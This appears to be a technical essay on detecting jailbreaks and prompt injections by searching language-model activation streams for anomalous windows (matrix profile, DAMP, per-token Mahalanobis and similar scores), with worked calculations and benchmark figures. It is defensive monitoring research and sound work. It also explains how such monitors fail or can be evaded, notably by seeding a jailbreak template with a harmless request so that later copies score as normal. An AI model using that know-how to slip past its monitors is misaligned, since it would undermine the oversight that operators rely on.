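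Luo and colleagues tested these features on prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in material that an AI agent reads. They trained a probe at the end of the untrusted passage, then applied it up to 350 tokens later. Fast features and standard SAEs gave the strongest signal at the passage itself, but their accuracy fell towards chance at later tokens, where slow features kept a clearer signal. They trained the probe on labelled examples, so the test does not show that a discord search would have found the injections. The results suggest using fast features to locate an attack and slow ones to detect its lingering effects. But slow features also track the subject of the text, so a harmless change of subject could easily produce a discord.

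### Searching several channels at once

Most of these reductions leave more than one channel. The simplest way to combine the channels is to add up their distances, but this can fail. *Matrix Profile for Anomaly Detection on Multidimensional Time Series* (Yeh, Der and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with eight channels in which the anomaly affects only one. Ordinary variation in the other seven outweighs it, so the highest total falls in the wrong place. Researchers call this the K-of-N problem, in which an anomaly appears in K of N channels and nobody knows in advance which ones.

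The solution starts from a distance tensor, which contains the distance between windows i and j in channel k for every i, j and k. To compute a score from the tensor, a program must find each window's nearest neighbour and pick out the most anomalous channels, in either order.

Post-sorting computes an ordinary matrix profile for each channel, then sorts each window's scores across channels from largest to smallest. Pre-sorting takes each pair of windows and sorts their distances across channels, also from largest to smallest, then finds the partner that gives each window the smallest value at each rank. In both methods, the first value in the sorted list is used to detect anomalies in at least one channel, the second those in at least two, and so on.

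The order matters when, for example, channels A and B normally rise or fall together, but in one window A rises while B falls. Each window has 4 values, so the distance between a rise and its mirror image is 4, the maximum possible.

| Odd window compared with | Distance in A | Distance in B | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both rising | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Both falling | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Smallest in column | 0 | 0 | 4 |

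Post-sorting takes the smallest distance in each channel. Both are 0, because A matches one window and B matches another, so the odd window looks normal. Pre-sorting first takes the larger of the two channel distances for each pair of windows, and the smallest of these is 4. It detects the broken correlation because the same window has to match in both channels. For the same reason, a pre-sorted score is never lower than the post-sorted score of the same rank.

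Broken correlations could matter a lot in a language model. Features for chemistry and for children's stories may each be common in normal traffic, but a request that combines them may be an attempt to disguise something, or it may be for a school project.

Computing the distances takes time proportional to n²d, where n is the number of windows and d the number of channels. Post-sorting adds little to this, while pre-sorting multiplies it by log d. An operator who needs only the first value can avoid the extra factor by taking the maximum instead of sorting. In timing tests by Yeh, Der and colleagues, this "pre-max" version took almost exactly as long as post-sorting, and they chose it for data without labels. For 1,000 tokens, 20-token windows and 4,096 channels, it would compute about 1.9 billion distances, which is feasible for a single conversation.

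### From 38 channels to 4,096

Accuracy is a bigger concern than speed. The method was competitive on the 119 datasets that Yeh, Der and colleagues used, but those had 2 to 38 channels, and raw activations from Llama-3-8B have more than a hundred times as many.

Suppose post-sorting uses a threshold that flags 1% of normal windows in each channel, and the channels vary independently. With 38 channels, 32% of normal windows will have at least one flagged channel. With 4,096 channels, practically every normal window will, and the average window will have 41. To flag only 1% of normal windows overall, the operator would have to raise the threshold until each channel flagged about one window in 400,000, and most real anomalies would probably fall below that threshold.

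Taking the maximum across channels before the neighbour search pushes ordinary distances close to their upper limit. In one channel, two unrelated 20-value windows of random noise are typically 6.3 apart and can't be more than 8.9 apart. The largest of 38 such distances is typically about 7.7, and the largest of 4,096 is about 8.3. With that many channels, nearly every pair of unrelated windows is far apart in at least one channel by chance, which leaves little room for an anomaly to score higher.

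Adding up the distances causes a different problem, called distance concentration. In the same example, the squared distance in one channel varies from pair to pair by about 23% of its mean, but the average over 4,096 independent channels varies by only 0.4%. The closest of 900 unrelated windows would be only about 1% closer than a typical one, so being the nearest neighbour would mean very little.

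These calculations assume that the channels are independent and the windows are unrelated. Real channels are correlated, so 4,096 of them behave like a smaller number of independent channels. If normal windows have true matches, those matches will be closer in many channels at once and stand out clearly from the rest, so concentration does the most harm when patterns do not recur.

Activation anomalies may also affect more than a few raw channels. Each channel on a factory floor is a sensor with its own physical meaning, but in the residual stream, as Fernando and Guitchounts note, individual channels have no privileged role, and a meaningful direction can run across many of them. K may then be in the hundreds, so the first few values in a sorted list would be the wrong ones to use. SAE features are more like sensors, but there are even more of them than raw channels.

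*Sketching Multidimensional Time Series for Fast Discord Mining* (2023) proposes adding channels together before searching. After one pass over the data, the search time doesn't depend on the number of channels. In one of the paper's examples, a discord in one of five channels is still detectable in their sum. But a simple sum of 4,096 independent, equally noisy channels has 64 times the noise of one channel, so a subtle anomaly confined to one channel would disappear. The method's guarantee covers only significant discords, and holds with high probability. For a first experiment, it would be safer to reduce the activations to a few dozen components or chosen features, because the multichannel matrix profile has already been used with that many channels.

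### Whether normal patterns recur

This work is useful only if ordinary activation streams repeat themselves. The available measurements do not settle whether they do, but some are discouraging.

Activations persist from token to token. Lubana and colleagues found that the activations of the 500 preceding tokens could account for up to 80% of the variance in the current one. Luo and colleagues found that after a feature becomes active, later activations continue to point partly in its direction. This effect faded more slowly in real documents than in text spliced from unrelated sentences. Patterns can still recur, but persistence makes nearby passages resemble one another, so a long anomaly is more likely to match its own continuation.

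The statistics of the stream also change as the text goes on, which conflicts more directly with the assumption. In Lubana and colleagues' data, activations at later positions varied in more independent ways, and the correlation between tokens a fixed distance apart depended on where in the text they were. Later windows therefore have more ways to differ from earlier ones and may score higher for that reason alone. A single threshold for the whole conversation would then produce too many alarms near the end.

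Activation values also have heavy tails, meaning that large values are more common than a bell curve would predict. The most extreme values, called massive activations, depend little on meaning. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, gave LLaMA-3.2-1B sequences of five random tokens with no start marker. In the example they show, only the first token, a Czech word, had massive activations. Values in this model can reach about 400. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) reports that massive activations occur most often on the first token, but also on punctuation, line breaks and words such as "the" and "of".

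The first-token spike appears once in every conversation, so a search within one conversation is likely to flag it every time. Dropping the first token solves this. Spikes at later tokens can instead hide anomalies. In a 20-token window with one value of 400 and the rest between −1 and 1, z-normalisation turns the spike into about 4.4 and puts the other values within about 0.01 of −0.23. Any two windows with a spike in the same place then match almost perfectly, whatever the rest of the text is about.

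Ugail and Howard's experiment suggests that generation has distinct dynamical regimes, such as explaining something or repeating a phrase. An exponent that measures lasting correlation averaged between 0.67 and 0.72 across their five conditions, where 0.5 would mean no lasting correlation. The evidence for separate regimes is limited, because with 15 runs per condition, only the difference between structured explanation and very random sampling remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The statistics also need checking, since the paper's averages and standard errors imply a much clearer difference between explanation and repetition than its reported test result does.

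A discord search relies on sequences that repeat closely, value by value, so even well-separated regimes would not be enough. A recording of steady rain has the same statistics throughout, but no two seconds of it match. If explanations are like that, every window of an ordinary explanation will be far from its nearest neighbour.

Tokens make close repetition harder because they are not a fixed unit of time. A common English word may be one token, while a rare name or a word in another language may take several. For example, if a slightly different wording adds one token to a pattern that alternates 1 3 1 3 1 3, the window can become 1 3 3 1 3 1. The first two values still agree, but the other four are opposite. The distance between the windows is 4, which is more than the 3.5 expected of uncorrelated windows. Some time-series distance measures allow stretching, but they are slower, and the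 fast matrix profile algorithms do not apply to them directly.

Before anyone builds a monitor, a simple experiment could test whether the chosen series repeats enough for discords to mean much. A researcher would compute the matrix profile of a real activation stream and of an artificial stream with the same overall statistics but no repeated passages. If windows in the real stream are no closer to their nearest neighbours than windows in the artificial one, the series does not repeat enough.

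## Choosing what each window is compared with

Whether a window has a close match depends on what it is compared with. An operator could compare it with other windows from the same conversation, a stored collection of normal traffic, or everything the model has processed so far. The distance calculation is the same in each case, but the detectors catch different anomalies and fail in different ways.

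### Searching within one conversation

A self-join compares a series with itself. For a single conversation, it needs no stored data or access to other users' activity, but there are few windows to compare. A 300-token prompt has 281 windows of 20 tokens, and the search can compare a window in the middle with only 242 of them because the rest overlap it. If a user pastes an error message into an otherwise ordinary email, the error message will probably be the discord.

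A self-join can miss a conversation that is anomalous throughout, just as it can miss a model stuck in a loop. If a user writes nearly the whole prompt in a cipher, the discord may be the one sentence in plain English.

### Searching a reference library

An AB-join compares one series with a separate one. Here, series A is the new conversation and series B is a reference library of stored activations from traffic believed to be normal. The two never overlap, so the search can use every library window except those that span two stored conversations. A prompt in cipher would now score high from beginning to end, as long as the library contains no similar cipher text.

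An AB-join's reliability depends on its library. Harmless requests that the library doesn't cover will score high, and if the library includes an attack by mistake, later copies of that attack will score low.

### Searching everything so far

A left matrix profile compares each window only with earlier ones, as a live monitor must. If an operator runs it over all of a deployment's traffic, the earlier traffic serves as the reference library, and the profile measures how much each window differs from its closest earlier match.

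Lan, Chen and Zhao (2021), in *Anomaly Detection on IT Operation Series via Online Matrix Profile*, ran a left profile on measurements from computer systems and found high scores during the initial "warm-up" stage because there were few earlier windows to match. A live search within a single conversation would have the same problem at the start of every conversation. With 20-token windows, the 21st window is the first that has any earlier window to match. Starting from a library of earlier traffic avoids most of this problem.

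### Twin freaks

When copies of an anomaly match and so hide each other, Lu and colleagues call it the "twin freak" problem. It is easy to reproduce by writing out the first 13 numbers of the earlier example twice:

1 3 1 3 1 3 3 1 3 1 3 1 3 1 3 1 3 1 3 3 1 3 1 3 1 3

With m = 4, the odd window 1 3 3 1 now occurs at positions 5 and 18. When it occurred once, it was 2.83 from its nearest match. Now both copies score 0, as does every other window in the series, so the search finds nothing.

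The scores of the two copies depend on the comparison:

| Where the search looks | Window at 5 | Window at 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest match anywhere in the series | 0 | 0 |
| Nearest earlier match | 2.83 | 0 |
| Second-nearest match anywhere in the series | 2.83 | 2.83 |
| Library containing only 1 3 1 3 1 3 1 3 | 2.83 | 2.83 |
| The same library with one 1 3 3 1 added | 0 | 0 |

Lu and colleagues show the same effect in a heart recording with two kinds of abnormal beat. One kind occurs once, and both the full and the left profile find it. The other occurs several times, and only the left profile finds it, at its first occurrence.

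It is unclear how common the problem is outside artificial series like those designed to disadvantage the matrix profile. Lu and colleagues' results suggest that it matters in real data too. On 250 series from a 2021 competition, the left profile had an accuracy of 0.512, compared with 0.416 for the full profile, and they attribute the difference to anomalies with near-twins. They were testing their own method, which still failed on almost half of the series.

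### When many users copy one jailbreak

Jailbreaks often spread as templates that people copy word for word, changing only the request at the end. The resulting conversations can be almost perfect twins. A language model computes each activation from the current token and those before it, so two conversations that open with the same instructions and the same template have practically identical activations until their texts diverge.

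A self-join on one conversation is unaffected, because the template usually appears there only once. A self-join on a whole day's pooled traffic would miss every copy. A left profile would flag only the first copy.

Raising one alarm instead of thousands makes review easier, but later copies of the template won't raise another. If the reviewer dismisses the alarm, or the first copy arrived before monitoring began, the template is treated as normal traffic. An attacker could arrange this by first sending the template with a harmless request.

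Lu and colleagues suggest finding later copies of an attack with an ordinary similarity search. The operator would move confirmed attacks from the library to a separate list and raise an alarm whenever a new window was close to one of them. This should work well for exact copies, though it uses labelled examples. Lan and colleagues instead check whether a window's closest match was flagged and, if so, leave the decision to a different kind of detector.

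### Using a more distant neighbour

The other remedy is to compare each window with its k-th nearest neighbour. Yeh's system uses the fifth. With k = 2, both odd windows in the example above score 2.83 again, while windows in the regular parts of the series still score 0. *Matrix Profile Goes MAD* (2020) describes the general case, in which the k-th neighbour reveals an isolated group of k similar windows. If the series contained a third copy of the odd window, k = 2 would no longer work, so k has to be at least as large as the number of copies.

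Nobody knows the right value of k in advance. Boniol and Palpanas (2020) write in *Series2Graph* that a value that is too small or too large causes both missed anomalies and false alarms. Chen, Zhou and colleagues also call choosing k an open problem. Both groups were proposing rival detectors, but the difficulty is real. With k = 15, any legitimate pattern with fewer than 15 close matches looks unusual. If 5,000 people copy a jailbreak, k would have to be at least 5,000 to flag it, and most rare but harmless requests would then score high too. A larger k can handle a few repeats within a conversation or a lightly contaminated library, but not a popular jailbreak template.

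A gentler version adds up the distances to all K nearest neighbours, so one close match lowers the score without eliminating it. *High-performance Time Series Anomaly Discovery on Graphics Processors* (2023) attributes this version to Thuy and colleagues.

Finding more neighbours also takes more computation. After accepting a neighbour, the search has to skip the windows that overlap it, or the second-nearest match would usually be the nearest one shifted by a step. The simplest method repeats the search k times. Yeh, Der and colleagues instead select the k × m closest windows in a single pass and sort only those. With k = 15 and windows of m = 20 tokens, this sorts 300 windows instead of the whole library, so the extra neighbours add little time when the library is large.

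### How DAMP searches a growing stream

Computing a left profile over live traffic means searching a longer history with every token. DAMP (Discord Aware Matrix Profile), an algorithm by Lu and colleagues, avoids most of this searching. Like HOT SAX, it records the highest score so far and stops checking a window once it finds a match at a distance below that score.

For each window, DAMP first searches a short block of data just before it for a match whose distance is below the record, the highest score found so far. If there is none, DAMP doubles the length of the block and searches again, until it finds such a match or reaches the beginning of the series. If it reaches the beginning, the window's score is exact and becomes the new record if it is higher than the old one.

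DAMP searches backwards because patterns drift, so a match is most likely in recent data. Its block lengths are powers of two because the underlying Fourier transform runs much faster at those lengths. On Lu and colleagues' computer, searching 524,288 points took 0.025 seconds, but searching one point fewer took 0.177 seconds.

DAMP then compares the current window with a stretch of later data, called the lookahead. It rules out any window there whose distance to the current one is below the highest discord score so far, because that window has an earlier match too close for it to be the top discord.

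The 26-number series shows both steps. Suppose the blocks and the lookahead start at 8 numbers and DAMP begins at position 5. The first odd window has only one earlier window to match, at distance 2.83, which becomes the record. While processing windows 6 to 9, DAMP crosses off windows 10 to 17, so the next window it processes is 18, the second copy. The 8 numbers before it contain no window closer than 2.83, so DAMP doubles the block to 16, finds the first copy at distance 0 and stops.

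At window 19, DAMP finds a match at distance 1.84 in the first block and records 1.84 as the score, although a perfect match exists further back. Most scores are approximate like this one, and a window that DAMP has crossed off takes the score of the window before it. Lu and colleagues warn that this can produce long, high plateaus that look like anomalies. Only the highest peaks that the search was set to find are reliable.

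A monitor would need a small change, because a single extreme window early on would set a record that later anomalies might never reach. The operator could replace the record with a fixed alarm threshold. Every window that raised an alarm would then have an exact score, because the search would have gone all the way back.

In Lu and colleagues' tests on varied real data, more than 99.999% of the backward searches ended in the first block. DAMP processed eight million readings from one channel of a heart recording in 22.3 seconds on a desktop computer, or more than 300,000 a second. Adding a second channel slightly more than doubled the time. If the time kept growing in proportion to the number of channels, DAMP would process about 15,000 tokens a second with 20 channels and about 73 with 4,096. DAMP also adds up the distances across channels, so it can miss an anomaly confined to a few of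 them unless the operator substitutes one of the sorting methods described earlier.

DAMP may also be less suited to language model traffic than to heartbeats. The data just before a conversation usually come from an unrelated user, so the best match may be far back. Lu and colleagues mention a similar exception for electricity demand, where a day's best match is often the same day a week earlier. If few windows have a close match anywhere, many searches will run to the beginning of the stream, which is the slowest case.

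The lookahead adds no delay in a prompt, which arrives all at once, but it delays the alarm in a reply. Waiting for 32 more tokens may be acceptable if the operator can still withhold the text, but not if the user is already reading it. DAMP also works without lookahead, but Lu and colleagues say that looking ahead makes it at least ten times faster.

### Results by type of comparison

Yeh, Der and colleagues tested the matrix profile against 19 other detectors on 119 multichannel datasets, and chose the type of join based on the training data available. They used a self-join when they had no training data and an AB-join when the training data were known to be normal. When the training data had labels, they placed the training and test series end to end, ran a self-join on the result, and used the labels to choose settings such as k.

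| Training data | Datasets | Comparison | k | Result for the matrix profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48 | Self-join | 15 | Behind k-means, but not significantly; ahead of 11 others |
| Labelled | 25 | Self-join on both series | Tuned | Ahead of both alternatives |
| Normal only | 46 | AB-join | 1 | Behind Telemanom, but similar on precision and recall |

K-means groups similar windows into clusters and scores each window by its distance from the nearest cluster. Telemanom is a neural network that predicts the next values and flags large errors. The matrix profile was the only method that did well in all three settings, partly because most of the others could not run in all of them.

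The best values of k fit the twin-freak explanation. Without clean training data, when anomalies may recur in the series, using more neighbours helped. With clean data, one neighbour usually worked best, though k made little difference. Yeh's later tests on TSB-AD gave a similar result for self-joins on multichannel series, where k = 15 did best on the tuning data by both of the criteria he used.

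The average AUROC was 0.757 for self-joins and 0.717 for AB-joins, but the two were tested on different datasets, so this does not show that self-joins are better. Scores also varied widely between datasets, with standard deviations above 0.2. Yeh, Der and colleagues set k by hand for the unlabelled cases and studied its effect on the same datasets, which may have inflated the results slightly. For a language model, the most useful finding is probably that one neighbour is enough if the library is clean.

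### Whether the library should keep updating

A monitor could keep adding new traffic to its library or leave the library fixed. *In a Streaming World, Should You Stand Still?* (Parrino, Ajenjo and colleagues, 2026) compares 10 detectors that keep updating with 19 that learn from an initial batch of data and then stay fixed. The comparison uses the multichannel series from TSB-AD and the area under the precision-recall curve, which resembles VUS-PR but allows no tolerance at the edges of an anomaly.

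The fixed detectors did much better. On the 142 series with enough initial data to vary the batch size, they averaged 0.281, against 0.171 for the updating ones. Halving the initial batch changed the averages to 0.270 and 0.184. But the groups also differed in design. Most of the updating detectors were designed to find unusual single points, whereas many of the fixed ones analyze windows or use larger models. On series with only single-point anomalies, the best four detectors from each group did not differ significantly.

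A fairer comparison uses the same detector with different reference data. Nearest-neighbour methods improved substantially when Parrino and colleagues had them compare new data with the initial batch instead of the whole series. They attribute the improvement to similar anomalies in the whole series no longer masking one another, which is the twin-freak problem. The initial batch helped even though it could contain anomalies.

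Parrino and colleagues also selected 75 series whose data changed markedly over time. The updating detectors generally lost less accuracy on these, but the most accurate detectors were still mostly fixed. The study did not include the matrix profile or DAMP, and its data came from sensors, medical recordings and computer systems, not language models. It still gives some reason to start with a fixed library and replace it deliberately, instead of adding every new conversation to it.

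### Size, contamination and approximate search

Storing activations from one layer takes about 8.2 GB per million tokens, at 4,096 channels per token and two bytes per channel. A million tokens is only 1,000 conversations of 1,000 tokens each, and a billion tokens would take 8.2 TB. Keeping 20 components instead of 4,096 channels cuts these figures to 40 MB and 40 GB.

Searching is a bigger obstacle. Each new token completes one new window, and comparing it with a million library windows in 4,096 channels takes about 4.1 billion distance updates. At four arithmetic operations each, that is 16 billion operations, about as many as Llama-3-8B uses to process the token. Reducing the channels to 20 components cuts the search to about 20 million updates per token, or around half a percent of the model's computation. With a library of a billion tokens, the search would again exceed the model's computation,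 by a factor of about five.

A larger library covers more normal behaviour but also contains more attacks. If one conversation in 1,000 is a jailbreak, a library of 1,000 unfiltered conversations will contain about one, and a library of a million will contain about 1,000. With k = 1, a single copy of a jailbreak template in the library is enough to give later uses of that template a low score. Adding data also lowers scores in general, because there are more candidates for each window to match, so the operator has to reset the alarm threshold whenever the library grows.

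A smaller library can work almost as well. Lu and colleagues describe Golden DAMP, a version that searches a fixed, curated collection of acceptable behaviour. The idea comes from manufacturing, where food engineers may spend a day making a recipe under every combination of conditions they expect. Such a collection needs only one or two examples from a thousand nearly identical heartbeats, because the rest add almost nothing.

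If every near-duplicate removed from the library is within a distance of 0.5 of a window that remains, the triangle inequality ensures that the removal raises a new window's nearest-neighbour distance by at most 0.5. This limit holds only for k = 1, because the distance to the kth nearest neighbour at higher k depends on how many copies of each pattern the library contains.

Approximate search also saves time. A typical method sorts the library into groups of similar windows and searches only the groups most likely to contain a close match. If it computes exact distances to the windows it checks, it can overestimate a window's score but never underestimate it, as with an unfinished matrix profile. The operator can then run an exact search on the few windows that score above the threshold and cancel the false alarms without losing any real ones. This doesn't hold for methods that compress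 the vectors and only estimate the distances, because an estimate can also be too low.

### When the model or its users change

A library of activations is specific to one version of one model. Further training changes the activations, and a separately trained model need not represent the same information in the same directions. Even a new system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model) can shift the activations of all the text that follows it. After any of these changes, the operator would have to rebuild the library by running normal conversations through the new setup, which requires keeping the text as well as the activations.

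Changes in what people ask for are harder to deal with. When a company launches a product, thousands of customers may ask about something that isn't in the library. *Anomaly Detection and Root Cause Analysis for Microservice Systems* (2026) argues that no live detector can immediately tell a legitimate change from a real anomaly without outside information, such as release notes. Its detector flags an event that matches no known pattern, then counts how often it recurs. For a language model, frequency would be a poor reason to accept a new pattern, since a popular jailbreak also recurs often. Someone would have to review examples before adding them to the library.

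One automatic option is to compare each window only with recent traffic. Lu and colleagues recommend this for processes that drift, such as food production, where a night-time batch that runs too hot may stand out from the previous hour but resemble a normal batch from midday. It also limits the amount of computation. Lan and colleagues kept only the last ten days of data, which made their search about four times faster on long series but lowered the F1 score from 0.597 to 0.541. On shorter series, it changed neither the speed nor the F1 score.

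With a ten-day memory, legitimate monthly work, such as preparing a payroll report, would also count as new each time and might raise an alarm. The short memory would help detect an old jailbreak template that came back after a few weeks' absence, because the template would count as new again.

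## Window scores compared with per-token scores

A discord search is worth the added complexity only if it detects anomalies that simpler scores miss. The main alternatives score one activation or one token at a time. They need no window length or repeated sequences, and researchers have tested several of them on language models.

### How the per-token scores work

The Mahalanobis distance of an activation x is

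D(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

where μ is the mean of normal activations and Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how much each channel varies and which channels vary together. Suppose two channels each have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, with a correlation of 0.9. The activations (1, 1) and (1, −1) are equally far from the mean in ordinary distance, but their Mahalanobis distances are 1.03 and 4.47, because the channels normally rise together. A single activation can therefore reveal a broken correlation between channels, with no need for a window.

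This score treats normal data as one cloud around one mean. If normal traffic forms separate clusters, such as code and recipes, a strange activation halfway between them may lie close to the overall mean and look normal. A Gaussian mixture model fits several clouds instead. It estimates the probability density p(x) as a weighted sum of bell curves, one per cloud, and the anomaly score is −log p(x).

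A one-class support vector machine (SVM) draws a boundary around the normal data. With the usual kernel, its score is

ρ − Σ αᵢ exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²)

where the xᵢ are normal activations that training selects, the αᵢ are their weights and γ sets how quickly their influence fades with distance. The sum is large when x is close to many of them. A score above zero puts x outside the boundary, and a setting called ν limits the share of training examples that may fall outside.

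Nearest-neighbour distance is the per-token score most similar to a discord. It measures the distance from one activation to the k-th closest in a reference library of normal activations. A matrix profile would compute the same thing with one-token windows, a reference library and no z-normalisation. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, tested it on an image classifier after rescaling every vector to length 1. With the threshold set to flag 5% of familiar images, it caught an average of 71% of unfamiliar images across five collections, compared with 62% for the Mahalanobis distance. However, the Mahalanobis distance did better on three of the five collections.

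Token surprise needs only the model's output probabilities. If the model assigned a token the probability p, its surprise is −log₂ p bits. Four tokens with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4 have surprises of 1, 2, 3 and 2 bits, which average 2. Perplexity is 2 raised to that average, here 4, so it is already a smoothed per-token score.

These scores can be useful even when a classifier is already in place. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on data that left out seven kinds of failure, including jailbreaks and extreme flattery. Adding the Mahalanobis distance and perplexity raised average recall on those kinds from 39% to 45%. This was a bigger gain than they got from a classifier with 20 times as many parameters, though the combined system still missed more than half of the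 failures.

An older approach uses ranks to avoid assumptions about how the data are distributed. *Weakly Supervised Detection of Hallucinations in LLM Activations* (Rateike, Cintas and colleagues, 2023) ranked each value in a sentence's activation among the values for normal sentences, then searched a batch for the group of sentences with the most extreme ranks. In a batch of 800 statements, 80 of them false, one version of the search on OPT 6.7B picked out a group that contained about 60% of the false statements, and about 45% of that group was false. The method finds an unusual group within a batch, so it would not suit a monitor that must judge each conversation as it arrives.

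### What one activation per response can detect

Chen and colleagues provide the most useful benchmark for discord search. They tested six models with between 1.5 and 26 billion parameters. For each model, they collected about 206,000 safe examples, including maths problems, code, general instructions and correct refusals of harmful requests. They fitted the detectors on 80% of these and used the rest for testing. They also collected roughly 314,000 unsafe examples per model, consisting of requests for harmful content, toxic or hateful language, and attacks generated by eight jailbreak methods.

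After the model wrote its response, the researchers recorded one activation at the final token, from a middle or later layer (between layers 20 and 30).

Their two proposed methods first convert the activation into sparse autoencoder features and sort safe examples into clusters. FreqMask-KM keeps only the most frequently active features and measures the distance to the nearest cluster's centre. LearnedMask-LoRA learns which features matter in each cluster, reconstructs the activation from them, and uses the reconstruction error as its score. Each cell below gives the AUROC, then the TPR at an FPR of 5%, both averaged over the three categories.

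| Model | Mahalanobis | Gaussian mixture | One-class SVM | FreqMask-KM | LearnedMask-LoRA | Supervised probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | 0.756 / 0.264 | 0.780 / 0.343 | 0.756 / 0.217 | 0.762 / 0.287 | 0.794 / 0.359 | 0.982 / 0.876 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.892 / 0.458 | 0.881 / 0.664 | 0.829 / 0.694 | 0.914 / 0.675 | 0.896 / 0.685 | 0.993 / 0.964 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.913 / 0.409 | 0.906 / 0.381 | 0.841 / 0.185 | 0.937 / 0.457 | 0.912 / 0.450 | 0.972 / 0.905 |
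| Qwen3 8B | 0.914 / 0.458 | 0.942 / 0.639 | 0.885 / 0.252 | 0.915 / 0.429 | 0.917 / 0.581 | 0.993 / 0.957 |
| GPT-oss 20B | 0.843 / 0.421 | 0.925 / 0.725 | 0.850 / 0.567 | 0.900 / 0.535 | 0.919 / 0.719 | 0.990 / 0.948 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.901 / 0.641 | 0.861 / 0.624 | 0.886 / 0.512 | 0.856 / 0.264 | 0.904 / 0.642 | 0.983 / 0.942 |

On the five larger models, the best unsupervised AUROC is only about 0.04 to 0.08 below the supervised probe's. But at an FPR of 5%, the probe catches between 22 and 45 percentage points more of the unsafe examples than the best unsupervised method does. On Llama 3 8B, the best unsupervised detector has an AUROC of 0.937 but misses more than half of the unsafe examples at the same FPR.

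No unsupervised method is best in every case, and the old Gaussian mixture often does as well as the new methods. More elaborate methods can do much worse. Deep SVDD, for example, which trains a neural network to map safe examples close to one point, did worse than chance on three of the six models.

The results also depend heavily on settings. On Ministral 8B, raising the number of clusters from 50 to 100 lowered FreqMask-KM's AUROC from 0.914 to 0.768. Chen and colleagues chose settings by AUROC, which requires labelled unsafe examples, so an operator without them might do worse. Accuracy also fell sharply when the test included harmless text from new domains.

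None of this tests windows, because each response contributes one vector and the score doesn't depend on the order of the activations. The vector comes from the last token, though attention can carry information to it from earlier tokens. Because the detector waits for that token, it can't stop a reply halfway through. A window search could raise an alarm earlier, but nobody has measured whether it would be more accurate.

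### When averaging over a window helps

Simple calculations show which anomalies a window score detects better than a per-token score. Suppose a channel normally has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a jailbreak raises its mean by 0.5 for 64 tokens. The signal-to-noise ratio is the change in a score divided by the score's normal standard deviation. For a single token it is 0.5, so a threshold with a 5% false positive rate would catch only about 13% of the shifted tokens.

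If the tokens vary independently, the average over 64 tokens has a standard deviation of 1/√64, or 0.125. The shift is still 0.5, which is now 4 standard deviations, so the TPR at the same FPR rises to about 99%.

Nearby activations are not independent, however. Suppose the correlation is 0.9 between neighbouring tokens, 0.81 at two tokens apart, and so on. A common approximation for the number of independent tokens that a window is worth is

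64 × (1 − 0.9) / (1 + 0.9) ≈ 3.4

The ratio is then 0.5 × √3.4, or about 0.9, and the TPR falls to about 23%, so most of the benefit of the window is lost. (The exact ratio for a window this short is 0.99.)

Ignoring this correlation would also produce too many false positives. *SLAM* (2026), a method for watermarking generated text, averages projections of activations and divides by a standard error that assumes independent tokens. It flags text that scores above 2, which should give an FPR of about 2.3%. With the correlations above and a 64-token window, the same threshold on the uncorrected score would flag about 31% of normal windows. *SLAM* also recalibrates its scores on text without a watermark, which corrects the FPR but can't recover the lost signal.

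Correlations in real activations may be harder to average away than those in this example. In *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026) used five open models to measure how similar activations are at increasing distances within a text. The similarity faded slowly, and more slowly in deeper layers. At long distances it levelled off above zero, because each text has its own average activation. When they shuffled the tokens in each text, only this constant part remained.

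The constant part limits how much a longer window can raise the signal-to-noise ratio. If the constant part accounts for a tenth of a channel's variance, the ratio for a shift of 0.5 can never exceed 0.5/√0.1, or about 1.6. An operator could subtract each conversation's average, but that would also remove any shift that lasted the whole conversation.

### Why a distance is not an average

A discord search squares the differences between two windows and adds them up. This detects a small, steady shift much less efficiently than averaging the values in a window. Random ups and downs cancel in an average, but their squares are all positive, so they accumulate.

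If two unrelated 64-token windows come from the same channel, with independent tokens and no z-normalisation, the difference between them at each position has a variance of 2. Their squared distance therefore averages 128, with a standard deviation of about 23. Shifting one window by 0.5 adds an average of 0.25 per position to the squared distance, or 16 in total, which is only 0.7 standard deviations. The same shift moves the average of that window's tokens by 4 standard deviations.

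Now suppose a single token is off by 5 standard deviations. A per-token score would flag it easily, but it adds only 25 to the squared distance, or 1.1 of that distance's standard deviations, so it barely stands out in the window score. The table compares both anomalies. In a single channel, the Mahalanobis distance uses the squared deviations in the third row.

| Score | Shift of 0.5 for 64 tokens | One-token spike of 5 |
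|---|---|---|
| One token's value | 0.5 | 5 |
| Average of 64 values | 4 | 0.6 |
| Average of 64 squared deviations | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| Squared distance to one unrelated window | 0.7 | 1.1 |

Correlation between tokens also makes the distance less informative. With the correlations used earlier, the distance's standard deviation rises from about 23 to 67. Adding channels can also make a shift harder to detect. If the shift affects only one of 20 independent components and the search sums all their distances, the ratio in the last row falls from 0.7 to about 0.16.

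Hiding a spike in per-token scores is sometimes useful, because isolated keywords can produce high scores in harmless text, such as "explosive" in a question about chemistry homework. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) trains its probe to require support from several windows for this reason. Whether a detector should ignore a spike depends on whether real attacks also show up as spikes.

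### What taking the nearest neighbour changes

The calculations above use one arbitrary comparison window, while a discord search keeps the smallest of many distances. With 1,000 unrelated candidates, the smallest squared distance is typically about 74 instead of 128, and its standard deviation across normal windows is about 9 instead of 23. The 5-unit spike adds about 18 to this distance, because the search selects candidates that happen to match the spike. This increase is roughly 2 standard deviations, compared with 1.1 for a single arbitrary window and 5 for the per-token score. The sustained shift adds about 11, or 1.2 standard deviations.

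Window scores can be much more sensitive when normal windows have true matches. Suppose a channel repeats a 64-token pattern, with an overall standard deviation of 1 but random variation of only 0.1 between repetitions. The squared distance between two repetitions averages 1.28, with a standard deviation of 0.23. Changing one value by 1 adds about 1 to the squared distance, which is more than 4 of those standard deviations. The changed value may still be ordinary for the channel as a whole, in which case a per-token score would miss it.

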